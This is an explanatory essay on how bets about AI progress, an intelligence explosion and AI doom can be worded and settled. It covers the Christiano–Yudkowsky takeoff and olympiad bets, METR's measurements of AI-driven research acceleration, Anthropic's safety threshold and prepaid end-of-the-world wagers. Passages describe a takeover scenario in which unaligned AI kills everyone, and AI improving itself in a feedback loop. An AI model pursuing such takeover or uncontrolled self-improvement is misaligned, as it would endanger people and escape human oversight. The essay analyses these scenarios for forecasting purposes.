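In March 2025 Litt made a bet of his own. He doubted that AI would soon do high-quality mathematical research alone, and Besiroglu, who had by now also changed sides, bet that it would. Under the terms in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the best AI models must be able to write number theory papers by March 2030 that are as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025. They must do so without detailed mathematical guidance and with no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt judges the outcome. He staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning to break even.

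The budget was a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician write such a paper. Litt wrote under the Manifold question that he and Besiroglu were really discussing whether the best models would surpass top mathematicians at research, and he called the market an "imperfect proxy" for that. He was unsure what to do if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and intended to favour Besiroglu if the case was unclear.

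In July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad, Willison (2025) quoted Litt's warning that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. On 1 August OpenAI published ten new results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Litt conceded within days, more than three years before the deadline.

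The *Annals* had not accepted any paper written by AI, and Litt said that the winning condition "still has not happened". In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he said he had imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. "That is definitely not true," he said, because the best AI work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. The models still lacked many of the skills that people use in research, but could do without them because they were far above people in other respects, such as how much they knew.

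His concession was honourable, but it meant that nobody had to test the terms. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten problems, under a fiftieth of the allowance, but had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. If only one attempt in 50 worked, each success would have cost up to $100,000, the whole allowance. Some mathematicians also doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper.

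Even the Riemann proof would not have clearly settled the bet. Litt had said in 2025 that Besiroglu should expect to win if AI proved it autonomously, but Alpöge supplied mathematical guidance. An *Annals* paper is also supposed to give readers ideas they can explain themselves, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil such ideas from the proof's 17.4 million lines.

### Why a task can fall without general ability

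Bettors choose hard tasks because people who can do them can usually do much else. A person who proves new theorems can almost certainly plan a child's birthday party, but the same may not be true of AI. In August 2026 the Planned Obsolescence forecaster judged that AI had met the mathematics forecast at least "in spirit", but could not tell whether AI could yet organise the party from start to finish. John McCarthy had earlier found that a machine did not need broader abilities to play chess well, because brute-force search was enough.

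A good win condition needs a result that an adjudicator can check, which makes the problem worse because developers can train a system on checkable results by automatically rewarding each success. The forecaster notes that tasks chosen for being easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI. AI will therefore tend to complete lists of checkable tasks before it reaches general ability. Tasks like writing a Pulitzer-caliber book may take AI longer, but the bet then depends on the judges' taste.

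Sceptics and believers may make similar forecasts about the tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take decades without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Suppose such a sceptic gives AI an 80% chance of passing a test by some date and a believer gives it 90%. If AI passes, an observer who found both views equally credible should raise their credence in the believer's view from 50% to only 53%. A failure would be more informative, lowering it to 33%.

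Better lists could reduce the problem. The parties could agree on a large pool of tasks and draw a random sample just before the deadline, so that nobody could prepare for particular ones, much as Caplan's rule does with exams. They could require one system to do all the tasks, as Marcus eventually did. For the prize-caliber tasks, judges could rank AI and human manuscripts together without knowing which was which. A sceptic could still reply that success on the sample doesn't amount to general intelligence, but would have fewer grounds for disputing the result.

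However, an intelligence explosion may not need general ability. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, a system that cannot write a decent novel could still start the loop Good described in 1965. Someone who wants to bet on that loop would learn more from the pace of AI research than from Marcus's questions about films and novels.

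## Can the speed-up itself be bet on while it is happening?

A bet on an intelligence explosion can pay out before the explosion is over only if both sides can see an early sign of the feedback loop. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for such a sign.

### Two theories with the same near future

Both men expected AI to become far more capable than people, but they disagreed about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defined it in terms that economists could check. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

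Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. An economy that accelerates smoothly must pass through the lower rate before it reaches the higher one. On Roodman's curve, for example, output doubles between about 2035 and 2039, so someone who had bet on slow takeoff could collect about five years before the first one-year doubling begins in about 2044.

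Someone who had bet on Yudkowsky's version probably could not collect, because nobody would be left to settle the bet. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI system killed everyone within seconds. He thought world output tended to stay on trend because regulators and other slow institutions held new technology back. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. His scenario fits Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff only if output includes whatever the machines then do with the solar system, and Yudkowsky was happy to argue on that basis.

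Ordinary technical progress could not show which view was right either. Yudkowsky accepted that AI would improve through many small steps, but he denied that small steps in design must have small effects. Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built spaceships. The first nuclear reactor was nearly identical an hour before it sustained a chain reaction. Smooth progress up to the last moment is therefore compatible with both views.

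Christiano gave only a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and offered to bet on it provided that automation was the cause. Four such years could raise output by as little as 46%, so he could have won without a slow takeoff by his own definition. He also saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, so he suggested paying Yudkowsky early if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. But Yudkowsky did not expect a year like that. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as companies paying good programmers $10 million a year, but Christiano did not expect many of them.

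### A gold medal instead

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned a gold medal within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%.

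They staked reputation, which Christiano measured in bits. The winner's credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men gave to what happened:

- gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- no gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit means that an observer who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano later stopped recommending this update to observers because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

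In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. One reader doubted that this met the bet's terms yet. The bet took its terms from an existing challenge that required developers to publish the AI before the contest, and neither company had done so. Yudkowsky had objected to that rule at the start and said he meant that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano, as quoted on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, said the confusion over dates arose early in their conversation, before he had looked at actual problems. These questions didn't affect the market, which would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged the feat. Christiano did, and it resolved to yes.

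Christiano did better on a forecast that Yudkowsky had not bet on. He gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. He defined this in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 in certain cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The 2024 contest was such a case. Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed, but not problem 3, so their success did not count. In 2025 both gold-medal models failed on problem 6, which was the hardest problem under his definition.

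The result is weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, but he also called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so a surprise there could not show whether progress also jumps in crowded fields. After the market resolved, one commenter admitted losing track of "what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

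### How long a task AI can finish

Since then researchers have begun to measure the pace of AI progress more directly. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate to find the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it should complete half the time. In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and this had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27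 hours.

Outsiders can check much of this because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used them to redo the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So a bet on the doubling time is much safer than a bet that AI will reach, say, a 100-hour horizon. The true doubling time could still differ from the estimate if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Only METR can test this, because it has not released the necessary data.

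A bettor would also depend on METR's choices. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, some tasks are private, and METR has limited capacity, so it may skip a model.

The larger problem is that the measure stops working at the speeds a believer expects. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. METR would have to find people willing to spend that long on a single task. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the horizon would grow a hundredfold in a year to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and timing people on such tasks would take longer than the year of growth being measured. METR's earlier set of tasks had already become unreliable above 16 hours.

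The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If choosing what to investigate is the slowest part of AI research, the loop could stall there while the time horizon kept doubling.

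### METR inside Anthropic

The loop runs inside companies, and in 2026 Anthropic let METR look for it there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

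These figures would not have settled a bet cleanly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If he had bet that it would stay below 1.3, he would have lost on the headline figure but won on the lowest estimate, 1.1.

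Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. The public evidence fits several explanations. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are added. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well.

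*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for right answers). Nobody attributed that doubling to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and looks much the same, so it may be the same one-off gain arriving late. METR may have seen evidence against this but cannot publish it, so two bettors who disagreed about the cause would still have no way to settle their bet.

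In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose half of normal progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double total progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If finding new methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, labour must speed up by 3², or nine times. Cotra settles on a labour speed-up of about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

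The match is weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own speed badly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing.

Even a speed-up caused by AI need not be an explosion. Cotra points out that faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI must contribute more and more to hold progress at double the old pace. If the acceleration compounds instead, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. One measurement cannot distinguish these cases, but a second in late 2027, using the same method and baseline, could. A result near two times the old pace would suggest a single step up, and a result near four times would suggest that the acceleration is compounding.

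### Two numbers from OpenAI

OpenAI has published its own evidence of acceleration. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the agents and judged the results, and outsiders don't have access to any of these.

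A careful bettor would worry about the words "handed to them," because the success rate depends on which tasks researchers choose. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers hand over equal numbers of each, the success rate is 50%. If they learn what the agents are good at and hand over four easy tasks for every hard one, it rises to 68% without any improvement in the agents. The rate could stay flat while agents improve, if researchers keep giving them harder work. A percentage also cannot track explosive growth for long, since 46% can double only once without exceeding 100%.

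OpenAI's other number is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave a probability *p* to the word or word fragment that came next, its loss there is −ln *p*, and the published figure is an average. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same withheld sample of the company's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The probability a model typically gave to the correct next word or fragment therefore used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

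Loss has an advantage over the share of tasks because nobody has to decide which answers are good enough. But the test text is private, and OpenAI admits there is little of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into fragments differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. He thinks a measurement error is unlikely to explain the sudden fall but cannot rule it out.

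AI research assistants may not explain the speed-up either. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it produced around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. Delayed results from human research would bend the curve just as a feedback loop would.

Loss also misses everything that models learn after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which loss has now broken its trend while the Epoch index and METR's own index have not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well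 models use a longer output, but nobody has confirmed that explanation. A person who bet on faster progress in 2026 could therefore have won if the bet was settled by loss but not if it was settled by capability.

Deliberate pauses could also distort future bets on loss. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits for loss and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply and discussed the drawbacks of such limits. If companies adopt them, engineers will deliberately stop loss from falling, and a sceptic could win the bet even though an intelligence explosion was under way until the companies paused it.

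### A threshold that expectation can meet

Anthropic's safety policy already includes a trigger that applies when research accelerates. As Cotra summarises it, the trigger requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version was less certain and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold of 2. In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.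 On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

If two people had bet in August on whether Anthropic would cross the threshold by the end of October, the believer could have cited METR and the sceptic could have cited the date of the announcement. Changing "cross" to "announce" would have settled the dispute but made the bet about a company's decision. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had commercial and legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Its employees would also have known the answer before anyone else.

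The word "expect" is the biggest problem. Howard's clairvoyant could not tell what a company expected without judging its state of mind, and no later event could show that the threshold had not been met. If progress slowed to its old pace in 2027, Anthropic would have been wrong, but it would still have expected the speed-up in November 2026. A threshold based on expectation is sensible for a safety policy, because a company should prepare before the danger arrives, but bettors need an event that has already happened by the time anyone pays.

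### One sentence to sign

The least bad basis for a bet is probably the public Epoch index. Epoch AI, which is not an AI developer, calculates it from benchmark results, and it has no fixed maximum. The record score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. A wager on the loop could read:

*If the highest score of any publicly available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index is, at any time up to 31 December 2028, at least 90 points above the highest such score on 31 December 2026, with both scores taken from the same edition of the index, the sceptic pays the believer $750 within 30 days; if not, the believer pays the sceptic $250 by 31 January 2029.*

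The gap between GPT-4o and o3 was 22 points, so the believer needs about four more leaps of that size in two years. The threshold has to separate a loop from a single acceleration:

| Path of the record score | Gain in 2027 | Gain in 2028 | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at its old pace | 15 | 15 | 30 | Sceptic |
| Doubles its pace once | 30 | 30 | 60 | Sceptic |
| Doubles its pace once and also jumps by 20 | 50 | 30 | 80 | Sceptic |
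| Doubles its pace every year | 30 | 60 | 90 | Believer |

A clairvoyant could settle nearly all of this. The rule about editions matters because Epoch AI may recalculate old scores when it adds benchmarks. The parties should also name a substitute in case Epoch AI stops publishing scores, and state whether a model that only approved customers can use counts as "publicly available".

The believer could still lose unfairly. If models master every benchmark in the index, their scores will barely reflect further improvement, so Epoch AI would need harder tests. Companies might also keep their best models for their own research, or governments might delay a release. In either case, the loop could be running at full speed while public scores barely rose. A sceptic could lose unfairly too, if a burst of spending on chips or another backlog of human ideas produced the 90 points. Adding "because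 of AI research assistants" to the terms would exclude such cases, but settling the bet would then require the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The early payout helps a believer who expects a fast loop only if the loop takes months. If Yudkowsky is right about the last few seconds, the index will look normal until no one is left alive, so the early payout will never be made.

Bettors who care most about what happens inside the companies could let METR decide. Anthropic's redactions did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions, so METR could answer a yes-or-no question fixed in advance, such as whether Anthropic's models improved at least four times as fast in the year to October 2027 as they did before October 2025. The bettors would only have to agree to accept the ruling, without ever seeing the data. Anthropic would have to invite METR back, and METR would have to be willing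 to rule. METR would also need a more precise method, since it estimated a twofold speed-up in 2026 but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

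## How can the winner collect if the world ends or money loses its meaning?

A bettor could be right about an intelligence explosion and still gain little or nothing from winning. Nobody would be left to settle the bet if the machines killed everyone. If they instead made everyone immensely rich, the loser could easily pay, but the winner would hardly need the money.

Abundance distorts the odds even when the loser pays in full. Suppose a believer stakes $250 against a sceptic's $750 on explosive growth, which implies a probability of 25%. Suppose also that such growth would make both of them ten times richer, and that an extra dollar would then matter a tenth as much to them. The $750 prize would be worth the equivalent of $75 today to the believer, so the break-even probability rises to 250 ÷ (250 + 75), or 77%. A believer who puts the chance at 60% should therefore refuse the bet. Someone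 with the same 60% estimate should take the sceptic's side, because he would have to pay only if he had become ten times richer.

### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky dealt with the first problem by reversing the order of payment. Caplan, who considers the worry that AI will end the world fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 straight away. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" has ended the world before 1 January 2030. If the world does end, Yudkowsky will already have had the $100 to spend.

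The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of the resources that humanity could have used in space to things of little human value. If anyone is still alive on the surface, Caplan wins. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AGI under their control, though he probably couldn't collect. If everything looks normal, the two men will treat the world as intact, even if an AGI might be deceiving them. Their heirs take over the bet if they die.

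These rules determine the winner without guaranteeing payment. If a disaster left a few thousand survivors, Caplan would win the bet, but no court could enforce the debt.

Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year after inflation. Suppose that Yudkowsky spends the $100 at once, that savings earn a real return of *r* a year, and that he puts the chance of doom within *T* years at *p*. The repayment costs him the equivalent of 200 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T* today, but only if the world survives. He therefore gains on average if:

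100 > (1 − *p*) × 200 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T*

which is the same as:

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* ÷ 2

With *r* at 2% and *T* at 13 years, he needs a chance of doom above 35%.

The result is very different if he saves the $100. Doom would wipe out the savings, so he gains nothing by being right. If the world survives, his $100 will have grown to $129 and he will owe $200, a loss of $71. He should therefore refuse the bet whether he puts the chance of doom at 1% or 99%. If Caplan would otherwise have saved his own $100, he gets $200 instead of $129 in a surviving world and has nothing either way in a ruined one. The chance of doom therefore doesn't affect either side's decision, and the bet amounts to a loan at 5.5%.

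Caplan more or less agreed, writing that he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner objected that this made it an ordinary loan, since the end of the world would cancel his own mortgage too.

A lender also risks default. Caplan does better than with savings at 2% if his chance of repayment is above 129 ÷ 200, or about 65%. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower is linked to his belief, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to keep money for 2030. Another thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

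The bet also doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 35% or more. He stressed that it did not necessarily represent a strong belief. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he proposed this one half in jest to make Caplan's winning streak favour human survival.

### Borrowing to prevent the end of the world

A larger version followed in 2024. Vasco Grilo, who later made the unemployment bet with David Manheim, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Greg Colbourn, a PauseAI supporter, will pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million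 a year. He calculated that he would do better than with a global share fund if he received at least 60% of the repayment.

Colbourn then accepted a bet with Caplan on the same terms as Yudkowsky's, except for a shorter wait (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid if the world survives | Length | Real interest | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
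| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% a year | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | Over 19% a year | About 46% |

The last column assumes that the pessimist spends the money at once and that savings earn 2%. Caplan pointed out that doubling his money in under four years is a much better deal for him than in 13. He added that people who believe in doom should now find his defeat easier to foresee, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected. But a 35% chance of doom over 13 years is about 3% a year, while 46% over less than four years is about 16% a year. A pessimist's estimate of the yearly risk would need to have risen roughly fivefold to make the new terms as attractive as the old ones.

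Grilo's post started a long argument about whether such a bet can ever make sense for the pessimist. One commenter claimed it can only if the pessimist plans to spend everything before the debt is due, because what matters is how much people consume, not how much they hold. Colbourn replied that his main aim was to reduce the chance of doom. He thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. He also expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if the world survived.

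Both replies could justify the bet, but they also make it less informative about how likely Colbourn thought doom was. If a euro given to PauseAI now is worth more than two euros in 2028, he should accept even if he thinks doom is very unlikely by then. The same is true if his investments double, because he can leave his own €10,000 invested and repay Grilo from the proceeds. His acceptance might therefore show confidence in PauseAI or in cryptocurrency. He put the chance of doom at about 50%, which made the bet roughly even before interest, because his expected repayment was half of €20,000, or €10,000.

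Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that Colbourn could have done better by borrowing 10,000 elsewhere, giving it to PauseAI and paying back about 15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might become more expensive. He also wanted publicity, which a bank loan would not bring. One reader objected that people who bet for publicity while presenting the bet as a statement of belief make all bets harder to interpret. The objection is fair when readers see only the odds, though Colbourn was open about his motives.

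Caplan says he has never met a believer in doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is some evidence against people who say they are nearly certain of doom within a few years, but weak evidence against someone who puts the chance at 20% and so sees an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

### Making the promise hold

Collateral would protect the optimist but take away most of what the pessimist gains. To guarantee €20,000, Colbourn would have to lock up that much of his own money so that he could give away €10,000 of Grilo's. As one commenter told him, he would do better to donate €10,000 of his own. A house might work better as collateral, since he could keep using it. But another commenter had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract.

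bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, tried a different legal form. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each one only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on the date. Colbourn repays one and a half times the money instead of twice, but he repays it sooner, so the real interest rate is again about 21% a year. The first instalment also gives an early sign of whether he will pay. The population rule is more sensible than Caplan's, because it cancels the debt after a catastrophe that leaves too little of society to settle it. bruce warned that the deed might still not be enforceable.

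Paying the winnings to charity, as Long Bets also does, makes defaulting more embarrassing and can save tax. It doesn't help if humanity goes extinct, and in a world of abundance the charity may have no problems left to solve.

All of these bets adjust the repayment for inflation so that it still buys the same goods, but the winner may no longer care about those goods. A winner who had become a hundred times richer would barely notice the price of a good dinner.

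Tying the stake to the stock market can partly solve this. The economist Robin Hanson bet Joshua Fox that the first AGI to dominate would be copied from human brains, while Fox bet on AGI built from ordinary algorithms. Under the terms in Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, the loser owes the settlement-day value of $3,000 invested in a fund tracking large American companies on the day of the bet. If growth makes the bettors ten times richer and the fund also rises tenfold, the prize remains the same share of their wealth. In the example of the $250 and $750 stakes, this would lower the break-even chance from 77% back to 25%. Stakes at Long Bets would do much worse because they are held in a conservative fund, which Gwern guesses earns at most 3% a year.

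Betting in shares doesn't work if the companies that own the machines are outside the fund, if nobody respects old property claims, or if everything worth having is free. Hanson and Fox therefore agreed to cancel their bet if its terms make little sense by the time it comes due. A commenter on Caplan's post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, he needs only a 1% chance of winning to break even, provided the $1,000 is still worth something when he gets it.

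Money might instead become more important. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future in which people's wealth determines how much AI labour they control. They compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and their efforts largely cancel out. A believer in that future should prefer to collect after the Singularity, so a bet that pays them first would be a poor deal.

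Hanson has also suggested a market in tickets to a survival shelter, whose price would rise with the fear of disaster. Fox notes that a ticket is valuable only if shelters help, the holder has time to reach one and the people at the door still honour tickets. The blog Strange Loop Canon suggests that forecasters stake their reputations on specific predictions about AI, so that their standing rises if the predictions come true. A pessimist could gain from this if warning signs appear years before the disaster, but not if there are none.

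Pessimists could instead bet on events that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. Suppose someone gives a moratorium a 10% chance, and expects an 80% chance of survival with it and 20% without it. Winnings are useful only to a survivor, so this person should be willing to pay up to:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

That is 31 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the moratorium passes, although the buyer gives the moratorium only a 10% chance. The price would therefore be a poor forecast of the moratorium, and nobody could infer the buyer's view of doom from it without also knowing the buyer's forecast of the moratorium.

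### A ten-metre diamond

In the summer of 2005 the economist James Miller proposed a bet on abundance in which the money would be paid at the start. He offered Ray Kurzweil a small sum in return for a solid diamond sphere, ten metres across, to be delivered on an agreed date decades later. If nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) had made diamonds cheap by then, Kurzweil could deliver the sphere easily. If not, he would be ruined or in default, but either way nobody would have to decide whether the Singularity had arrived.

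Kurzweil refused. He replied that everything he wrote about could come true and a diamond that size might still be hard to make, for physical reasons nobody yet understood. This is a good objection, because making the diamond would show progress in one kind of manufacturing, and his forecast is mainly about intelligence.

Arnold Kling (Econlib, 2005) thought Miller was making a bad bet, so Miller asked how much Kling would want for making the same promise. Kling gave a 70% chance that the diamond sphere would cost $100 in 2030 and a 30% chance that it would cost $10 million, for an expected cost of about $3 million. Discounted at a real interest rate of 3%, that is about $1.4 million in 2005, so Kling would have needed that much up front even though he thought the sphere would probably cost only $100.

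Kling also argued that if diamonds became that cheap, his family would be so rich that winning would hardly matter, and that he would need money most if progress was slow and the diamond was expensive. Miller answered that someone who expects to be rich in 2030 should be eager to take money now and pay later. That is true if he does become rich, but Kling was worried about the future in which he would be no richer and would owe $10 million.

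The numbers were also much too low. One reader calculated that the sphere would weigh about 1,842 tonnes and that the carbon alone would cost more than $33,000, even if bought as cheap coal. Another noted that without the progress Kurzweil predicted, nobody could make such a diamond at any price.

### Are interest rates already the bet?

If a prepaid bet on doom is a loan, the bond market may already be the largest bet on the Singularity. Yudkowsky proposed a market in which believers in an early apocalypse would receive money first and repay it later. According to Fox, Hanson pointed out that the factors that set an interest rate are hard to separate, and Yudkowsky gave up the idea.

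Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates are informative all the same. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If many people thought either outcome was close, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise. A standard approximation is:

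real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × expected growth in consumption

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 2, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate, and each point of yearly extinction risk adds one. Growth of 30% a year would push rates far above any in modern experience.

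In *AGI and the EMH*, the post that became the paper, the three economists concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either AGI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. They prefer interest rates to share prices because the prospect of AI can push shares either way. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those profits, and extinction would eliminate them.

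Their theory has some support. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth. But the data start in 1985 at the earliest and the periods overlap, as they did in the reruns of Simon and Ehrlich's bet, so there are few independent cases.

Interest rates are also an imprecise measure of extinction risk. If investors saw a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, spread evenly, the yearly chance would be about 0.7%. Under the formula, that would raise interest rates by only about 0.7 percentage points, a change that ordinary economic news could easily cause or hide.

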